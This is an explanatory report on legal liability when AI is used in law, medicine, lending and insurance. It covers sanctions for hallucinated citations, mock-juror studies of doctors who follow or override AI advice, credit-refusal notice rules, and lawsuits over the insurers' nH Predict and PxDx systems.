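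In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked the cases his opponent cited. The judge imposed no sanction, because the lawyer had cited nothing false himself, but said lawyers must do a basic check of such cases.

The client suffered more directly in a California dispute over a pet dog. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of the dog, and his former partner's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter refusing. His own lawyer did not notice and drafted a proposed order that cited both cases as real, which the trial judge adopted. The appeal court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on fake cases, but held that Torres Campos had forfeited the point because his lawyer had not objected and had drafted the order herself.

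Lawyers who find fake citations can recover their costs. The *Whiting* inquiry began when the city used a footnote in its brief to question the citations, and the court awarded the city its fees. In New York, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

The legal basis for punishing a lawyer who misses a fake citation in someone else's filing is weak. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctions on lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a "slippery slope". Rule 11 and the candor rule concern a lawyer's own statements. The dog case fits those rules because the lawyer put the fake cases into an order she drafted herself. *Noland* is better understood as limiting what the court would do for lawyers who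 had not helped it.

The duty of competence supports a narrower expectation. A lawyer can hardly answer an opponent's argument without reading the cases it cites, so she should usually notice if one cannot be found. She should then alert the court promptly and record the time she spent on the problem, in case the judge awards fees.

### Whether clients have won negligence claims

Sanctions punish lawyers and may repay opponents, but they rarely compensate the client. A client who lost money because of a hallucinated citation normally has to bring a negligence claim to recover it. No prominent judgment has yet awarded a client damages on this ground. Clients may still have recovered money, since insurers settle many malpractice claims privately. Charlotin's database would not show those payments because it tracks how courts respond to filings.

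Causation is hard for these clients to prove. Charlotin told AFP (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026) that some lawyers still win despite hallucinations because they were right on the merits. Their clients have lost little. A client who lost must show that she would have won with a competent brief. But *Whiting* repeats an observation from *Noland* that AI is more likely to invent a case when few or no real authorities support the argument. An invented case may therefore be a sign that the client would have lost anyway.

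A client has a better claim if the sanction itself destroyed a good case. The New York judge who awarded the $39,000 had earlier imposed sanctions that ended the case without a decision on its merits. A client could also seek compensation for smaller losses that are easier to prove, such as fees paid for a useless brief or the cost of replacing a lawyer whom the judge removed.

### What the count of incidents shows

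Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, began compiling his database in April 2025. It covers decisions around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The earlier totals below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* and Charlotin's own page. The October figure comes from Vaquill AI, and the latest from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

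| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 |
| December 2025 | 712 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

The number of new cases in each quarter is more informative than the cumulative total, which can only rise. Robert reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

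Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. The four quarterly figures sum to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database had only 712 cases in December 2025, so he must have found many of the others later. Similar additions could easily erase the 6 percent fall between the first and second quarters, but are less likely to erase the 19 percent fall between the first and third.

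The steep rise in 2025 is also hard to interpret. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) counts 37 American cases in 2024 and 524 in 2025, and concludes that the legal profession persistently lacks professionalism. But three other things also changed.

More people now use AI to draft court filings. Stanford researchers found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, up from almost none in 2022 (Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*). If AI-assisted filings increase tenfold and incidents fivefold, the error rate halves even though the number of incidents rises. Nobody can calculate the actual error rate with confidence. One AI detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

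**More people looked for fakes.** Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to check for, and Charlotin finds cases through referrals and automated searches. His database began only in 2025, so it is more likely to be missing earlier cases that drew no attention at the time.

**Many of the filers had no lawyer.** People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill AI counted in October. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a collection of 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents, they account for 64 percent and lawyers for 18 percent. People who represent themselves owe the court honesty, but they are not breaching a professional's duty of competence.

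American entries involving lawyers also rose, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 as of October 12, so self-represented filers do not explain the whole increase. The count is good evidence that hundreds of lawyers failed to make a basic check, but it cannot show whether lawyers as a group have become more careless.

Comparisons between firms have the same weakness. A Stanford CIS analysis of 114 American cases involving lawyers found that 90 percent of the firms were small or had only one lawyer. To conclude that small firms make more mistakes, one would need to know how many AI-assisted briefs they file. Small firms may also have less access to research services. The lawyers in *Mata* said their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases.

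A fall in the number of recorded incidents would also be ambiguous. A model that no longer invents cases can still misstate what a real case decided, and a judge would have to read the case to notice. If mistakes are shifting from invented cases to misstated ones, recorded incidents could fall faster than false statements of law in briefs.

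## When doctors follow, override or do not use a system

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI system about a shadow on a scan has no quick way to check which reading is correct, whereas a lawyer can look up a citation and know within a minute whether a system invented it. The radiologist may not learn whether she was right until the patient gets worse, and if the patient sues, a jury will judge her decision knowing how it turned out.

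### Which decisions can lead to a claim

A doctor's legal position depends on whether the AI's advice was right, whether the advice matched usual practice, and whether she followed it. The table is based on the assumption that a patient is harmed only when the doctor makes the wrong choice.

| The AI's advice | The doctor | If the AI was right | If the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches usual practice | Follows it | No harm | Harm, but she gave usual care and has a strong defense |
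| Matches usual practice | Overrides it | Harm, and she departed from both usual practice and the AI's advice: the weakest position | No harm |
| Departs from usual practice | Follows it | No harm | Harm, and she needs experts who will defend the departure |
| Departs from usual practice | Overrides it | Harm, but she gave usual care and has a strong defense | No harm |

In half of these combinations the patient is not injured, so no malpractice claim follows. In the rest, courts have traditionally compared the treatment with what other doctors do, whatever the source of the advice. A doctor who gave usual care can call colleagues to testify that they would have done the same. A doctor who departed from usual care needs a medical reason, and a software recommendation is a weak defence on its own.

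*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) summarizes a 2019 argument by three American law professors, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, that a doctor who accepts an unusual AI recommendation increases her risk of liability. She gains nothing legally if the treatment succeeds, and if it fails she cannot defend herself by showing that she followed customary practice. If she ignores the recommendation and gives usual care, she has a good defense even when the AI was right. Her safest course is therefore to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway. That wastes much of the tool's value, because the patients who stand to gain most from it are those for whom usual care is wrong.

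The incentive should be weaker in states that measure doctors against reasonable practice rather than custom. There, a patient's expert can argue that a competent doctor would have taken the recommendation seriously even if most doctors would have ignored it.

### How mock jurors judge those decisions

Tobia and colleagues tested whether ordinary people judge doctors as the theory predicts. In March 2020 they gave American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers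 analyzed 1,356 responses after excluding about 700, mostly from people who failed comprehension checks.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American courts use juries. Higher ratings mean that participants judged the decision more reasonable, which implies a lower risk of liability.

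| The doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give standard care | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Overrode advice to give standard care | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Followed advice to give nonstandard care | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Overrode advice to give nonstandard care | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

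(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint on a seven-point scale.)

As the theory predicts, all four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to give standard care and gave an unusual dose instead. The theory also predicts that a doctor who rejects unusual advice and gives the standard dose will be safer from liability than one who accepts it, but no group showed this clearly. The Americans in 2020 slightly preferred the doctor who accepted the unusual advice, and in the later samples the difference was not statistically significant. Both teams conclude that people consider both the AI's advice and usual practice, and that malpractice law may discourage the use of AI less than scholars feared.

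The penalty for overriding standard advice was much smaller in the second American sample, where the gap between following and overriding fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. The two teams recruited through different survey companies, so the drop may not reflect a change in attitudes, but the 2020 figure now seems an unreliable estimate of the effect's size.

The design also ties the doctor's decision to the quality of the advice. Because every patient came to harm, the advice was always wrong when the doctor accepted it and always right when she rejected it. Participants may have been punishing doctors for rejecting correct advice, rather than for overriding AI in general. Real jurors would also know the outcome, so the result is still relevant to a doctor's legal risk, but it is weaker evidence that people trust AI.

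### When the AI caught what the radiologist missed

The problem is sharper in radiology, because the AI's finding can be as simple as a mark on an image. Michael Bernstein, a researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues published an experiment on this problem in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 members of the public considered two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether participants learned how often the AI made mistakes.

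In the brain case, the radiologist missed the same bleed on the same scan in every version of the story. Just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

Some of this increase is defensible. A bleed that software found was probably visible, and the radiologist had a specific warning to look again. But jurors who reason this way also need to know how many similar warnings were false.

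### Why most overrides are correct

Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 scans, and 1 percent of the patients have a bleed. The system flags 90 percent of the scans with a bleed (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of the scans without one (its specificity).

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| AI clears the scan | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

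Only 90 of the 1,080 flags are true, or about 8 percent. The false flags outnumber the true ones because far more patients are healthy than sick.

Suppose a radiologist reviews every flag. She correctly dismisses 970 of the 990 false ones and wrongly dismisses 10 of the 90 true ones, so 99 percent of her 980 overrides are right. But only the ten patients whose bleeds she dismissed have a claim, so the 970 people she spared needless follow-up would not appear in court. In each of the ten trials, the jury would hear that the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had rejected its finding.

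Her lawyer could try to correct this impression by citing the *false discovery rate*, the share of flags that are wrong, which is 92 percent here. If the AI had also missed the bleed, the relevant figure would be the *false omission rate*, the share of scans the AI cleared that contain a bleed, which is about 0.1 percent.

A high false discovery rate can help a radiologist by making it more reasonable to doubt a flag, and a low false omission rate can help by making it more reasonable to trust an all-clear. In Bernstein's brain case, when the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants the false omission rate cut the share siding with the patient from half to about a third. He suggests that error rates help because people otherwise think of AI as magic. That explains why jurors might forgive a doctor who contradicted the AI, but it explains less well why they would forgive one who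 agreed with it. Those participants may instead have concluded that the bleed was hard to see.

A radiologist cannot justify a careless override by citing the 8 percent figure, because a flag still raises the chance of a bleed from one in 100 to one in 12, which is ample reason to look closely. The figure also depends on how common bleeds are among the patients scanned. In an emergency department where 20 percent of scanned patients have a bleed, about 69 percent of the same system's flags would be right, and a radiologist who dismissed most of them would endanger patients. A hospital therefore needs error rates for its own patients, because it cannot work out how far to trust a flag from the vendor's sensitivity and specificity alone.

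### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

Bernstein's team then tested whether a radiologist could reduce the penalty by changing how she used the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, which *Nature Health* published in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version she read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the other she read it first without AI and again after seeing the flag.

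The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (75 percent) found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care with a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) with two readings. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

In the second version, however, the radiologist both looks twice and forms an opinion before the AI can influence her. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes, so a hospital does not know whether two readings with the AI's answer visible both times would protect its staff equally well. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, adds that nobody knows whether two readings would help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

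Two readings also take more time, and in this scenario the patient suffered the same brain damage either way. The experiment measured only blame, though, and in practice an independent first reading might catch some bleeds that the AI misses.

An easier way for radiologists to avoid blame is to stop overriding the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Patients then go through extra imaging and worry. In the example above, a radiologist who accepted every flag would send 990 people without a bleed for follow-up to find the ten bleeds she would otherwise have dismissed. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images, which adds to the pressure because a patient's lawyer can easily find them.

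Mock verdicts can show which facts change people's judgments, but they cannot predict how often doctors will lose. Participants in the chemotherapy experiment read a short scenario and answered alone, without the expert testimony that would make up most of a real trial over a dose of 4,500 mg. The researchers also told participants in the later version to assume that the treatment had caused the harm, which is often the hardest point for a patient to prove. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but expectations about juries still influence what each side will accept, so the experiments remain useful to a hospital or insurer deciding whether to pay.

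### When not using AI could be negligent

A doctor cannot avoid these problems simply by refusing to use AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's conclusion that a professional may be liable for failing to use AI as well as for using it badly. The Taskforce's example is a radiologist who does not use a system that is very effective at finding cancerous tumors and available to her at reasonable cost.

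Under the *Bolam* test, a radiologist who did not use the system would defend herself by showing that a responsible body of radiologists also works without it. That should be enough while most departments work that way. The defence weakens as evidence for the system accumulates, because a judge may then find the practice illogical under *Bolitho*. Clyde & Co expects *Bolam* to remain central, with experts testifying about what was reasonable for the profession, task and situation. An American patient could also challenge the customary practice by citing *The T.J. Hooper*, the tugboat case, at least in states that no longer judge doctors by custom.

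A patient who claims that doctors should have used a system would need to show that it is accurate, but the strength of the claim depends on how much the system adds to what doctors already do. Suppose a hospital's radiologists find 92 of every 100 tumors without the software. If they would find 94 with it but send several hundred more healthy people for biopsies, a responsible department could decide against it. If they would find 99 with no more biopsies, and the software cost a few dollars a scan, refusing it would be hard to justify.

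The right defendant may be the hospital, since an employed radiologist rarely decides which software to buy. The patient still has to prove causation, and Clyde & Co notes that it may be difficult to establish what appropriate use of AI would have produced. An expert could run the old scan through the system, but the vendor may have updated the software since, so today's version may find a tumor that the version on sale three years ago would have missed.

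Adopting a system without preparation creates a different risk. According to Clyde & Co, the Taskforce treats failure to investigate a tool properly, or to make sure users understand it, as an important factor in deciding whether someone was negligent. A hospital that buys a tumor detector for fear of lawsuits but does not train its radiologists to use it might instead face a claim over the lack of training.

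### Why the standard may move

Recent results strengthen the argument for using AI. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36 percent with textbooks and online references and in 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

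*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulation used in an earlier version of the study. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If the patient's real doctors never ran a requested test, this model makes up a result consistent with the case. Another model grades the diagnosis, which counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one.

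This test is harder and more realistic than a multiple-choice exam because the AI must decide what to ask. MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and another who objects to expensive tests that would reveal little.

But the simulation leaves out much of what a court would consider:

- **Patients.** The case file answers in clear clinical language. A frightened patient may forget a symptom, and an examination can miss a sign.
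- **Healthy people.** Every one of the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases has a diagnosis to find, and most are difficult. They cannot show how often the system would find a serious disease in someone with a minor complaint.
- **Colleagues.** Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians. A generalist with a baffling patient would normally call a specialist.
- **Treatment.** A correct diagnosis helps only if it leads to better care, and the study did not measure what happened to patients.

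The study compares AI alone with doctors alone. In a claim for failing to use AI, the court would instead ask how well a doctor would have done if she had consulted the system. She might have dismissed a correct suggestion or accepted a wrong one.

The gap is smaller in some other tests. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model given patients' profiles and histories reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 percent of emergency cases, against 55 percent for physicians. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients would interact with MAI-DxO and researchers would compare its assessments with physicians', but it has not given a start date. Good results there would be much stronger evidence in court than any simulation.

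The standard of care could change soonest for puzzling cases in which a second opinion from AI is quick and cheap. If a patient has seen four doctors without a diagnosis, a fifth who never considered consulting a capable system would need some reason, such as the hospital's privacy rules or the lack of an approved tool. It would be harder to argue that she should have started the system's suggested treatment before confirming the diagnosis.

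### What courts have decided and what medical boards expect

As of 2026, no prominent ruling has settled whether a doctor was negligent for following, overriding or not using a modern AI system. Tacconelli and colleagues, writing in September 2026, cite the lack of real negligence cases as one reason for using simulations. Settlements hide some disputes, and others take years to reach judgment. Claims against the vendors of medical software, such as *Sampson v. HeartWise* in Alabama, raise separate problems of proof. For now, a doctor's lawyer has to reason from general malpractice law and experiments with mock jurors.

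The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the authorities that license American doctors, has been more specific. Its position on AI, adopted in April 2024, makes the doctor responsible for how she responds to a system's recommendation. If she follows the recommendation, she should be able to explain why, and following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. If she departs from it, she should record her reasons. The position is advisory, and each state board decides whether to apply it.

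A medical board doesn't have to wait for an injury before it acts, so it could discipline a doctor who approves every AI recommendation without reading it, even if her decisions have usually been right. The board would probably need a complaint or an audit to discover what she was doing.

Later guidance assigns more of the work to hospitals. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance that recommends training staff and monitoring how AI tools perform once they are in use. A hospital that follows it would also collect the local error rates that a radiologist needs to defend a reasonable override.

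Clyde & Co similarly advises clinicians who consult chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they asked it, how the answer applied to the patient and why they agreed with it. A radiologist with a thousand flags to review can't realistically write a full explanation for each one, but she can note in a few seconds that a flagged spot is an old calcification, unchanged since the previous scan. If she turns out to be wrong, the note shows the jury that she looked at the spot and had a medical reason for her decision.

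## Credit refusals and insurance denials decided by a system

Lenders and health insurers use software to make decisions about people who did not choose it and cannot see how it works. American law protects these people mainly through three duties, each narrower than those of a fiduciary or a doctor. A lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit and must not discriminate unlawfully, and a health insurer must often have a qualified person consider the individual claim.

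### From a score to a lawful notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify her. Bankers Compliance's *CFPB Issues Adverse Action Circular* quotes the regulation's requirement that the reasons be specific and "indicate the principal reason(s)". Telling her that she missed a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards is not enough.

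Suppose a lender's model awards points for five factors and refuses anyone who scores below 365, and an applicant scores 290. The lender can find the principal reasons for the refusal by comparing her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, a method that the official commentary on Regulation B accepts.

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
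|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 40 | 75 | 35 |
| Income | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| Late payments | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 60 | 55 | None (5 above) |
| Total | 290 | 370 | 80 |

The lender then turns the result into a notice:

1. **Pick the largest shortfalls.** These are profession and credit use. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant.
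2. **Check them against the model.** Average points on both factors would raise her score to 365, just enough to pass, so they do explain the refusal.
3. **Name the factors the model used**, in words she will understand.
4. **Send the notice on time** and keep a copy.

| Reason given | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|
| "You did not reach our qualifying score" | No. Regulation B treats this as too vague. |
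| "Insufficient projected income" | No. The model marked her down for her profession, and income cost her only 5 points. |
| "Your profession; high balances compared with your credit limits" | It should be. |

The second notice is based on a federal regulator's example, described in BH Law PLLC's *CFPB Circular 2023-03*. The lender may well have used the applicant's profession to predict her income, but she would think she needed a raise. Even the lawful notice gives her little information, because the commentary does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

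Many machine-learning models do not add up points for each factor. Suppose a model refuses only people who have both high balances and a new job. Changing either fact would reverse the refusal, so neither is plainly the principal reason. Lenders use explanation methods to estimate how much each factor contributed, but two methods can rank the same factors differently. A lender can at least change the factors it plans to name in the refusal notice and run the model again; if the score barely changes, the notice is probably wrong.

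### Whether the federal circulars still stand

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, addressed these models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In practice, a lender that cannot explain a model's refusals cannot lawfully use it to refuse people. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) adds that lenders may not choose reasons from the CFPB's sample forms if those are not the real ones.

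The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Whether the 2023 circular is still in effect is less clear. The CFPB has archived its web page, but the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, records in its library the withdrawal of the 2022 circular and not of the 2023 one.

The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, not from either circular, so the uncertainty matters less than it seems. An applicant can sue to enforce that duty. Giving a false reason is still unlawful, as it was in 2022, although lenders have lost some official guidance and the CFPB may be less interested in enforcement.

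The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself in a final rule published on April 22, 2026, and effective July 21. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three main changes, none of which removes the duty to give reasons. They concern discrimination, lenders' statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups.

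European law also covers the company that calculates the score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts such decisions and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind them.

### Discrimination without using race

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Removing these characteristics from a model's data does not guarantee equal treatment, because other data can stand in for them.

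One example is the loan default rate among a college's former students. Suppose a lender subtracts three points from an applicant's score for each percentage point of that rate. An applicant whose college has a 12 percent default rate loses 24 points more than an otherwise identical applicant whose college has a 4 percent rate. If 60 percent of Black applicants and 20 percent of white applicants attended colleges with the 12 percent rate, and the rest attended colleges with the 4 percent rate, Black applicants would lose an average of 9.6 points more than white applicants.

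Under the legal theory of *disparate impact*, a lender can be liable for such a difference without intending it. The lender can defend the variable by showing that it helps predict default. The applicant can answer that another model would predict almost as well with a smaller racial gap. The theory therefore gives lenders a reason to look for such a model before anyone sues.

The CFPB's 2026 rule removed disparate impact liability from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that this is the first time the agency has taken the position that the act does not authorize such liability, and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the rule. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the change severely weakens the agency's fair lending enforcement.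 Greenberg Traurig cautions that courts may disagree with the CFPB's reading of the act. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, they do not have to defer to it.

Intentional discrimination is still illegal, including deliberately using a variable as a substitute for race. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 allows disparate impact claims.

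### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts applied its 1967 consumer protection law to a lending model. On July 10, 2025, the state announced that the student lender Earnest Operations would pay $2.5 million to settle (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). According to *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025), the main allegation was that Earnest had failed to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting models would have a disparate impact on Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants.

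The state focused on two features of the lending process, a variable like the college default rate in the example above and a set of "knockout rules" that reject applications automatically. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* lists the variable among the allegations. A knockout rule can be a single line of code, so the case does not depend on how advanced the software was.

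Massachusetts and the student loan firm Earnest settled through an assurance of discontinuance, a formal promise that took the place of a court order, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025), though ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) reports that the state sued. Earnest agreed to set up a detailed governance structure for its models. No judge decided whether the models were unlawful or whether the state's theory was right.

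The settlement is still good evidence that a state can act without an AI statute. The CFPB's later rule did not repeal state consumer protection laws, but a lender could argue that a practice is not unfair if the federal regulator now permits it.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken entered a Wisconsin hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. His health insurer, an affiliate of UnitedHealth, later stopped covering his care, and someone appealed on his behalf. UnitedHealth Group admits these facts in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The parties in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* dispute how the company made such decisions.

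Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the federal government's own Medicare insurance. The plaintiffs allege that a program called nH Predict compared each patient with similar patients to estimate how much care the patient would need after leaving the hospital. They also allege that UnitedHealth followed the estimate whatever the patient's own doctor recommended, and threatened to fire employees who departed from it (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025).

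The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth knew the program was inaccurate, because more than 90 percent of claim denials and more than 80 percent of preauthorization denials were reversed. UnitedHealth Group denies these allegations and suggests that the claim-denial allegation relates to the whole Medicare Advantage market. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota recorded in 2025 that the company denied using nH Predict.

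Even accurate reversal rates would not show how often the program was wrong. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 100 patients appeal and 90 win. The reversal rate on appeal is 90 percent, but only 9 percent of all the denials are known to have been wrong. The 900 denials that were not appealed may have been correct, or the patients may have been too ill to appeal.

Patients must normally complete a four-level appeal process before they sue, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let them proceed anyway. He relied on their allegations that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and that it paid the few claims that came close to a final decision so that no court could review them. A judge must assume the allegations are true at that stage, so he did not decide whether UnitedHealth had done either.

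Five of the seven claims then failed because federal law pre-empted, or displaced, the state law they were based on. These were unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith and three claims under state statutes. To decide them, the judge would have had to consider whether UnitedHealth's denials or methods were reasonable, which federal Medicare rules already regulate. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived because the court only has to compare what UnitedHealth did with its plan documents, which said that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made coverage decisions.

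DLA Piper (2025) expects other plaintiffs to use this route, although an insurer could close it by disclosing the software in next year's plan documents. Medicare's rules would still require the insurer to consider the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes, but patients would have to rely on appeals and the federal regulator to enforce those rules.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has since ordered UnitedHealth to produce more evidence (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the order covers records from before the company adopted the program. The court cited a Senate subcommittee's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the company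 behind it, in 2019. That finding is stronger evidence than the reversal rates, but other policies may have changed at the same time, and the older records could help separate their effects from the program's.

In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs describe their loss as premiums they overpaid for a review they did not get. This theory of loss could make a class action easier, since they would not have to prove that each denial was medically wrong. It would also compensate patients for a broken promise rather than for their injuries.

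UnitedHealth stated in its September answer that the court had not certified a class. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of December 31, 2026, for requesting certification and required the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. These dates may slip because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked for proposals to extend other deadlines.

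### Cigna and PxDx

PxDx, the system in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, is simpler. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) recounts the plaintiffs' allegations that PxDx picks out claims for treatments that do not match preset criteria and that Cigna's doctors then reject them in batches without opening the patients' files. The plaintiffs allege that doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which comes to about 100 hours of review in total.

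The figures come from the news organization ProPublica. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory". In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether it is one makes little difference to the claims against Cigna, because Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary.

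In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue:

- **Use of PxDx.** Cigna showed that it had not used PxDx on the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung herself. They could not challenge the system. This was a ruling on evidence, which the plaintiffs had not rebutted.
- **Unpaid benefits.** All six failed because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. The judge allowed them to try again.
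- **Breach of fiduciary duty.** The other three could proceed. Cigna argued that doctors made the decisions because doctors used PxDx. The judge held that the promise of a medical director's decision could not mean an algorithm's decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button".
- **California law.** Two could proceed under the state's unfair competition law. A separate statute allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and the judge doubted that anyone could oversee an algorithm in 1.2 seconds per request.

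The last two rulings assume that the allegations about PxDx are true. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed an October 29, 2026 deadline for the plaintiffs to request class certification. The existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027.

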